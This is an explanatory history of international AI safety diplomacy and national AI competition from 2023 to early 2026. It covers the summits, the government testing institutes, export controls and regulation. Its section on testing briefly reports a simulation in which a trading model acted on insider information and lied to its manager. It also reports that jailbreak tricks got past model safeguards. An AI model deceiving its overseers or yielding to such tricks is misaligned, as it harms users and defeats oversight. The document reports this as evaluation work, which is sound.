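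Accounts differ on how many governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Martin counted 28, while Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, wrote of 29 countries. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 29 names: 28 countries, including Britain and China, and the European Union. The figure is sometimes given as 27, which leaves out Britain, the host. New Zealand joined in October 2024, making the total 29 countries and the EU.

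China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. He defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that the remark about rights alluded to the American chip controls. China's government could endorse a text about shared risks while objecting to American restrictions on Chinese industry.

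### A smaller group agrees on testing

On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing. The participants were ten countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States), the European Union, and developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

The agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), covers testing the next generation of models before and after release for dangers to national security, safety and society. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders tested frontier models developed in their countries. They planned to invest in their own expertise, work towards common standards and, if they could do so securely, share results with other countries where the models would be available. Developers also remained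 responsible for testing.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. But in the agreement itself, the participants only "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. They set no dates and did not say how long a tester should have with a model or what would happen if it failed.

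According to the chair's summary, several participants wanted to go further and suggested that governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others proposed treating models, at least those with certain abilities, as dangerous until their developers had proved them safe. Participants also proposed testing models during training as well as at the end, and setting standards for how often a system could fail or surprise its users. The delegates left all these proposals to later summits.

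### Two institutes without a veto

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute during the summit. Britain's was its Frontier AI Taskforce, renamed and made permanent, with Ian Hogarth still as chair. In her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". This is the clearest statement by a British minister that the launch was a reason for the government's work on safety, since Sunak's officials had not mentioned ChatGPT when they announced the summit. The comparison was a strange one for an institute meant to encourage co-operation, because the Soviet satellite shocked the United States in 1957 and started a race between the two countries.

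The institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. It would test models, research safety, and pass information between governments, companies and scientists. Ministers initially provided £100 million (about $125 million) and promised to maintain annual funding until 2030 if it was still needed. The institute had priority access to computers including Isambard-AI, a new supercomputer in Bristol. It employed two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024).

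The American institute had much less money. Raimondo's department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its job was to write guidelines, evaluate models and carry out research that Biden's executive order had assigned to NIST. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2024 financial year but cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became director in February 2024. The head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, the group that tested GPT-4.

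Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model, and the British institute relied on promises. Companies had already pledged to give the taskforce access to their models, and at the summit seven leading developers committed to let the institute test their next models before release, according to CSIS. But in April 2024 Politico reported, citing people close to the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to it. In June Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals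 With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

Neither institute could block a release. The British institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and took no responsibility for companies' decisions to release their systems. Ministers hoped it would give early warning of danger, and that companies and governments would act on the warning.

### How the institutes tested models

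The British institute described four main methods in February 2024:

- Sets of questions on a dangerous subject, which a computer could put to many models, gave a broad but shallow picture of what each knew.
- Experts then spent time with a model, probing its abilities and trying to break its safeguards.
- In studies of "human uplift", researchers would compare how well people carried out a harmful task with a model and with existing tools such as a search engine.
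- For agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, testers set whole tasks and observed how far the system got.

The institute had shown early results at Bletchley. On 101 questions about microbiology, the accuracy of language models had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Basic prompts immediately got past some models' safeguards. In a simulation by Apollo Research, a British safety group, a model managing a fictional company's shares received an illegal insider tip and acted on it 70% of the time. It then often lied to its manager about having received the tip. The institute cautioned that this was one artificial example, and that the demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to serve as robust evaluations.

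It also studied a harm that the summit had left out. Researchers asked a model to recommend careers for fictional teenagers. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomacy 13% of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian.

The two institutes' first published joint test was of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests, gave Anthropic their findings before the release, and published a report on 19 November. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, but the published biology results came only from the American institute, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

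In one test, the American institute had the model work as an agent to improve other machine-learning systems. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% matched the best that humans had achieved. The model averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. It solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. On the British institute's private challenges, it did better than the comparison models. Such comparisons show whether a release adds much to what people can already obtain. They are a poor measure of absolute danger, because attacking a defended network is harder than solving a practice exercise.

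The safeguard tests had the least reassuring results. Using publicly known tricks, testers from both institutes could usually get the model to answer questions it was supposed to refuse. Researchers had found the same weakness in other companies' models. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called the biology and safeguard results alarming and noted that the model could match human experts on some biology tasks when it had specialised software. Anthropic had the findings when it alone decided to release the model, and the public learned of them four weeks after the release. Whether the release was a mistake depends on how much harm the model could have done without its safeguards, which the tests did not settle.

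The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1 in December. According to NIST, they compared the model with four earlier ones from OpenAI and Anthropic and again gave OpenAI their findings before the public release. Within about a year of Bletchley, government scientists were testing leading models from two of the main American developers before the public could use them.

### Geneva and Seoul, May 2024

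Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California two weeks after Bletchley. Their officials held only one round while Biden was president, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions and wanted a leading role for the United Nations. The two sides issued no joint statement. But in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

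A week after Geneva, Britain and South Korea held the second summit, in Seoul and partly online. Leaders of the ten countries in the testing agreement and of the European Union, but not China, signed a declaration that added innovation and inclusivity as aims alongside safety.

The main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by sixteen AI companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out which severe risks the company would consider intolerable unless reduced, how it would tell when a model was close to posing them, and what it would do then. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

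This commitment went further than the White House promises of July 2023, which had no deadline and did not commit anyone to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, so for them it mainly confirmed existing practice. Its weakness was that each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

Delegates in Seoul also had the first edition of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 75 experts contributed, with an advisory panel nominated by the European Union, the United Nations and 30 countries, including China. The British government had asked for a summary of existing research without policy recommendations. The report covered malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as unemployment, a broader range of risks than the Bletchley summit had covered. The experts wrote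 that they disagreed about how quickly AI would advance and how likely people were to lose control of it. A full edition followed in January 2025. In a statement to MPs the next month, a British minister cited it and said that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

### The institutes form a network

In Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU also agreed to connect their work on safety science. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not include China, first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members were the European Commission's AI Office and bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

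Members agreed on a mission statement and a common approach to assessing risks, and governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Members also reported on their first joint test, of Meta's Llama 3.1. Several institutes ran similar exercises on the model, including questions in different languages, and found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results. This finding was useful because governments had promised at Bletchley to share results and work towards common standards, and institutes could not simply rely on each other's reports if their tests of the same model could produce different scores.

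The meeting took place two weeks after Trump's election, when nobody knew whether the American institute would survive. Both founding institutes later changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute and has since moved to the Cabinet Office.

### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

By 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a safety framework, according to METR, which tests AI models and grew out of Christiano's research centre. The twelve included all the large American developers, but none of the three Chinese signatories and not Mistral, France's leading developer. xAI released only a draft in time for the Paris summit, missed its own three-month deadline for revising it, and published a final version in August 2025.

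The frameworks also contain less than the companies promised. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failure can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the abilities at which they would pause development, although thresholds were the central promise at Seoul. The standard was demanding, since nuclear and aviation engineers have decades of accidents to learn from. The researchers also graded only documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice, but outsiders have little else to judge by.

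Some companies made their promises depend on what rivals did. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, even though the commitment was meant to hold under competitive pressure. OpenAI set conditions for any such adjustment, including that it would disclose the change publicly.

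In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google replied that it was honoring the commitments. They required openness but set no deadline for companies to publish their test results, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

### The dispute over what this achieved

Critics were right that the agreements were not binding, and the British government partly accepted the criticism. In February 2024 ministers wrote that all countries would eventually want to impose some mandatory requirements on the most capable systems, but that it was too early to do so. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" who warned of dangers to the British way of life and then declined to act. Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto and won the election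 that July. Kyle became technology secretary, but the government had still not introduced the law when Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history in 2025. They suggest that it may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies.

Martin defended the summit but shared some of the critics' worries about its agenda. He divided the participants into people who feared extinction, optimists such as Meta's delegation, and "securo-pragmatists" like himself, who saw a series of separate, manageable problems. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" while neglecting the flawed software that criminals and spies used every day, and he feared a similar mistake with AI. The institute's study of careers advice suggests that its staff also worked on everyday harms, but the two joint tests of 2024 concentrated on biology, hacking and software.

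Martin also expected countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria to demand more influence over what looked like an Anglo-American conversation. All three had endorsed the declaration, but none was part of the testing agreement or the institutes' network.

There is good evidence that the institutes depended on industry. They needed the companies' permission to test, recruited from the companies and considered borrowing their staff. The British institute kept its methods confidential so that developers could not prepare for the tests, and published only some of its results. There were sensible reasons for both practices, but they left the public having to trust both the institute and the companies. However, the institutes also published results that embarrassed Anthropic, whose co-operation they needed.

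The summit's defenders emphasised China's presence most. Sunak argued that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power, and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union had co-operated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. Drexel replied that Washington had "declared something close to economic war on China", and that American diplomats had found Beijing unwilling to keep common problems separate from the wider rivalry. He added that China might be using safety talks to gain time for its own industry. Events over the following year mostly supported Drexel's view. China stayed out of the Seoul declaration and the network, and the Geneva talks stopped after one meeting. But it took part in Bengio's report, agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons, and endorsed the declaration at the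 Paris summit in 2025.

The evidence for the institutes' technical skill is stronger. Before 2023 no government could have tested a frontier model by itself. Jack Clark of Anthropic said he would have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but Britain's "moves as quickly as a tech startup". Companies that volunteer for tests have reasons to be polite about the tester, but the published reports on Claude and o1 support him. They contain measurements that neither the British nor the American government could have made when ChatGPT was released.

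The last argument is that regular meetings create deadlines. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the summits with turning discussion at Bletchley into company promises at Seoul that fell due in Paris. Its co-authors include Bengio and two Google DeepMind employees, and former summit organisers took part in the workshop behind the memo, so contributors were partly assessing their own work. But the dates support the point about deadlines. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks or drafts in the ten days up to and including the opening of the Paris summit.

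## National competition beside and after the talks, 2023 to early 2026

On 17 October 2023, two weeks before delegates met at Bletchley Park, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In Beijing that day, Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, demonstrated a new version of its chatbot, Ernie, and said it had caught up with GPT-4, as Fortune (2023) reported. The next day Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for co-operation on AI risks and objected to countries using technological monopolies to hold others back. The United States and China were therefore already competing over AI when they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November.

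### The chip controls of October 2023

The October 2022 controls had covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated quickly but exchanged data more slowly. According to CSET's explanation of the new rules, American officials believed these chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models. The officials replaced the data-exchange test with two measures, total processing performance and performance density (performance divided by chip area in square millimetres).

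A chip for data centres now needed a full licence if its performance reached 4,800, or if its performance reached 1,600 and its density 5.92. A chip with a performance of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7 and needs a licence, whereas an older design that takes up 800 square millimetres for the same performance has a density of 2.5 and does not need one. The density test was meant to stop Chinese companies from replacing a few forbidden chips with many slightly weaker modern ones, while leaving obsolete products unrestricted.

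The United States also extended the controls to 43 more countries, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they bought. CSET gives the example of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time. Officials would probably refuse a licence to sell it to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably grant one for a French cloud company's Saudi subsidiary. Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers, which left a large gap in the controls.

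The link between the 2023 export controls and ChatGPT is weaker than the date suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), mentions military planning, electronic warfare and surveillance, but not chatbots. The bureau had issued the 2022 rule as an interim measure and asked for comments. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records 43 comments, so a revision was likely in any case. Nvidia had announced the A800 in early November 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

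ChatGPT greatly increased demand for chips that the 2022 rule had failed to cover. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new controls. American officials, quoted by CSET, had also begun to warn about chips that could "train frontier AI models" for uses such as missile guidance and cyber-attacks. They were now using the safety summit's vocabulary to justify a policy of staying ahead of China.

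### China's "war of a hundred models"

The US chip controls and ChatGPT's release shocked Chinese developers within two months of each other. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not come from China, given that the government had published its AI plan five years earlier. According to an August 2023 Fortune article, ChatGPT's success also seems to have surprised the large Chinese technology companies, even though they had invested heavily in AI for a decade.

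By September 2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, compared with 50% for the United States, according to figures from the brokerage CLSA in The Japan Times (2023). A Tencent executive called the competition a "war of a hundred models". The newspaper traced the craze to ChatGPT, but Baidu had been building its Ernie language models since 2019, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. ChatGPT's release led Baidu, like Google, to rush existing research into a product.

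The number of models is a poor guide to their quality. Li's claim to have matched GPT-4 rested on a company demonstration, and Ernie had 45 million users when ChatGPT had an estimated 180 million. In a remark the China Media Project quoted, he later complained that the war of a hundred models had wasted a great deal of computing power. With chips scarce, competition among Chinese companies could weaken China's position against the United States.

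China was also the first major power to write binding rules specifically for generative AI. Its regulators had a head start because they were worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings of people. A face-swapping app called Zao caused a public outcry in 2019, and the Communist Party's leadership called for rules the following year. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, finished them on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release.

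Those rules already covered software that generated text, possibly because of lobbying by Tencent. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, Tencent's research institute had promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfake", and regulators then adopted both the term and its much wider meaning. But regulators had not expected anything as capable or popular as ChatGPT, and quickly decided that they needed new rules.

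In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to ensure that both their training data and their models' answers were "true and accurate". *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) called this a potentially insurmountable hurdle for a chatbot. The final version in July required developers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted models that they did not offer to the Chinese public. The government also added three articles in favour of business. In one, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, it promised to put "equal emphasis on development and security".

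In practice, companies still needed permission, because they had to enter their models in a government registry and officials began withholding confirmation until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The tests, set out in a draft standard from October 2023, required that less than 4% of each training dataset be objectionable and that at least 90% of answers to sensitive questions, on subjects such as ideology, politics and race, be acceptable. Chinese officials could therefore delay a release, which neither the British nor the American institute could do, but they used this power mostly to control what chatbots wrote about politics.

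The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places these rules in a longer cycle. It describes a "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022, when the party restrained technology companies, and then a "Catch-Up Era," when the party loosened restrictions to revive the economy. ChatGPT was released just as the second period was starting. Its release and China's weak growth both gave officials a reason to go easier on developers, so their influence is hard to separate.

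### France and Germany protect their champions

The European legislators negotiating the AI Act had considered general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, contrary to a common account. In May 2022 France, which was chairing the talks between member states, proposed extending some duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The member states adopted a version of this proposal on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's launch.

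ChatGPT influenced later drafts of the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted providers of general-purpose systems to give information to the companies building on those systems, with an exception for open-source developers. Legislators then added a category for models powerful enough to pose risks to society as a whole. Ritchie and colleagues note that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold of 10²⁵ operations when legislators proposed it.

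In November 2023, when the negotiations were almost finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France had a promising new developer in Mistral, founded that April, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and campaigned against the rules. The duties France opposed went further than those it had proposed eighteen months earlier, when it had no such company to protect.

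The three governments also argued on principle that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, which had been the Commission's original approach. But they pressed this argument hardest once they had companies that might bear the cost. After the deal, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. In February 2024, weeks after the member states had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed those who had defended it as a European alternative to the large American companies.

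The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties but not from the additional ones for the most powerful models. The duties took effect in August 2025, and fines become possible a year later.

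A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the rules. France had wanted to shield Mistral from them, but by July 2025 the company had reportedly committed to the code, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Meta, a much richer American rival, refused to sign.

### Two weeks in January 2025

Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day, ending the requirement to report large training runs and safety tests. Three days later he signed an order on "removing barriers to American leadership" in AI. He told officials to undo any actions taken under Biden's order that hindered this goal, and to write an action plan within six months.

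The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, sees early signs of this change late in Biden's term, when his officials began to treat helping the AI industry as the government's main role. In his last week as president, Biden offered federal land for AI data centres and proposed limiting chip exports to most of the world. Trump kept the offer of land but dropped the export limits.

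On 21 January Trump stood beside Sam Altman and the heads of Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The money was private, not government spending, and much of it was not yet in hand. Trump promised to help with electricity and permits. The announcement is evidence that he had tied himself closely to OpenAI's expansion.

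The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its model R1 on the day Trump took office. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model. It was also open-weight, so anybody could download and adapt it. On 27 January, as DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The fall erased nearly $600 billion of Nvidia's market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at that point.

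Investors were reacting partly to DeepSeek's statement that training V3, the model underlying R1, had cost less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research, failed experiments or the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800s, which were designed to comply with the 2022 controls and banned when the controls were tightened in October 2023, so R1 could not show whether the tighter controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips.

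People drew opposite lessons from the release of DeepSeek's R1. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, and some critics concluded that the chip controls had only led Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Dario Amodei argued that the controls had become more important, because efficient engineers would achieve more with more chips. Williams (2025) wrote in *Winning the Defining Contest* that the story of American leadership in AI collapsed the month R1 was released. The actual balance between the two countries changed less. A 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues, put the best open-weight models between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek narrowed that gap, but the United States kept its advantage in chips.

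R1 was a technology shock, as ChatGPT had been, but no government responded by calling for a safety summit. A summit was already due in Paris two weeks later, and R1 made attendees more anxious about falling behind.

### Paris, February 2025

France had renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda. Shortly before the summit, Velasco and colleagues described a programme with separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and innovation and culture. They acknowledged that the wider agenda would interest more countries, but warned that it could draw the summits into general disputes over technology, such as those about social media, and weaken the focus on the most capable models. They proposed two parallel tracks, one for the countries and companies developing advanced AI and another, open to many more, for its benefits.

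The summit took place on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-chair. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He criticised European regulation and warned governments against partnerships with authoritarian states. European leaders also wanted to compete. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in France, and Ursula von der Leyen said the AI race was far from over.

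The declaration called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical, sustainable and safe. According to Özcan and colleagues, 64 signatories endorsed it, including China but not the United States or Britain. Vance, speaking for the United States, objected to excessive regulation. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Many observers suspected that Britain also wanted to avoid offending Trump, though British ministers denied this.

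The Paris declaration did not take up the detailed work on testing from Bletchley and Seoul, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. The United States and Britain did not sign, but their signatures would have changed little because the text imposed no binding duties. The companies' safety frameworks still came due in Paris as planned. The more serious loss was political, because the United States, home to most of the leading developers, had stopped presenting the dangers of their systems as a subject for summits.

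### New names for the institutes

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including child sexual abuse images and fraud.

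The new name brought only limited change. The institute had already concentrated on biology and hacking, and it kept its staff, its chair and its research on loss of control. But research like its 2023 study of bias in careers advice no longer had an obvious place there. The institute later published results from tests of more than 30 models and funded outside research on keeping AI systems under control.

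The American institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and its future was unclear until June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long. But he kept the centre as the industry's main government contact for testing, with cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons as its priorities. He also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

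In September 2025 the centre compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on safety, capability and cost. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models were also less capable and in many cases more expensive to use. The safety result is useful to anyone choosing a model. But Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI was winning, and the centre has an interest in that conclusion because its job is to promote American technology, so others will want to check its choice of models and tests.

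The centre continued to work with its British counterpart. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how testers from the two bodies had found security weaknesses in their systems, which the companies then fixed.

### Washington's plan and Beijing's

The Trump administration asked the public what its AI action plan should contain and received more than 10,000 responses, according to Public Knowledge's *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan*. In its response, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrowing and asked for protection from state AI laws. In 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for an AI licensing agency.

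The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It described the United States as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI and listed more than 90 measures. It proposed faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, support for open-weight models, and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. It also called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

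The plan contained more safety policy than its title suggests. It assigned the renamed centre to test frontier models for national security risks and called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also proposed stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might use to make a virus. These measures had few deadlines and imposed no legal duties on developers, but Biden's officials could have written much of their content.

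Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. China's accompanying plan included testing, risk assessment and a larger role for the United Nations. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank critical of Beijing, argues that China's proposals put sovereignty, state control, development and security first. The proposals would suit governments that want AI without outside scrutiny of how they use it. The offer of co-operation was also a way to compete, because China gains influence wherever its free models become the standard.

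### Delhi, February 2026

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 February 2026. It was the first in a developing country, and its organisers chose the themes of people, planet and progress. One of the seven working groups covered safety. The week before, the UN General Assembly had voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against.

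India's government published the New Delhi declaration on 21 February and announced that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and for wider access to computing power and other resources. The declaration's initiatives, all voluntary, included a charter on spreading AI to more countries and a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy.

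Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made separate promises in Delhi to publish aggregated data on how people used their systems and to improve tests in languages other than English. These promises were sensible and inexpensive. Unlike in Seoul, nobody promised to stop developing a model that proved too dangerous.

The United States signed without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in Delhi that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. It could sign because the text required so little of it. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of the strength of safety diplomacy. The Bletchley declaration had about a third as many, but its signatories agreed on a more specific account of the danger.

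### Words, money and what survived

Leaders in all four main jurisdictions talked about a race or about catching up. Not all of them acted that way, and some safety work continued in each jurisdiction.

| | What leaders said | What they spent or restricted | Safety work in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wanted "global dominance" | Sped up permits for data centres; relied mostly on private money; first tightened, then loosened chip exports | Voluntary testing by the renamed centre |
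| China | Called for self-reliance and shared development | Set up a 60 billion yuan AI fund and a 344 billion yuan chip fund | Registration before release; a new association for AI safety research |
| Britain | Promised to "win the global race" | Committed £2 billion to its AI plan; delayed its law on frontier AI | Testing and research by the renamed institute |
| European Union | Said the race was "far from over" | Aimed to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres | Legal duties for general-purpose models |

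American chip policy departed furthest from the rhetoric. In April 2025 Trump's officials blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2023 rule. They reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, for a 25% share. A government concerned only with winning the race would be unlikely to sell China the main thing China lacked. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but the payments suggest that Trump also treated the chips as something to bargain with.

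The Chinese figures in the table are closer to real public spending than the American or European ones, though state funds invest over many years and also include money from banks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association brings together existing research bodies, which gives foreign scientists a point of contact, but it faces difficulties at home and tension abroad. Özcan and colleagues note that China's binding rules focus more on content and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities.

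Britain's plan of January 2025 came from Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit. Shearer and Davies (2026) point out in *Code Dependency* that the government wanted growth and more "homegrown" AI companies. These aims recall the first purpose of the British taskforce in April 2023. Kyle was frank about his weak position. He said he was dealing with companies that outspent the entire British state on innovation, and that ministers needed "a sense of humility" and the kind of statecraft they had once reserved for other countries.

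The European Union was the only one of the four to add legal duties to test the most powerful models for catastrophic risks, but it was reconsidering other parts of the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, citing competitiveness and missing technical standards. It did not propose delaying the duties for general-purpose models, which were already in force.

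### How executives changed their language

Pérez-Urbina (*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, 2025) looked for a similar change among the people who run or finance AI companies. He uses "techno-supremacy" to mean excessive faith in technology as the answer to social problems, not the dominance of one country. He examined 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

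He labelled sentences that expressed such faith, for example by promising a utopia, and sentences that questioned it, for example by admitting a risk or proposing a remedy other than more technology. He then counted the labels per thousand words, giving the stronger kinds double weight. A text's "adherence" is its favourable total minus its critical total, so a text with a favourable total of 10 and a critical total of 5 scores 5. Its "balance" is the smaller total divided by the sum of the two, which in this example is a third.

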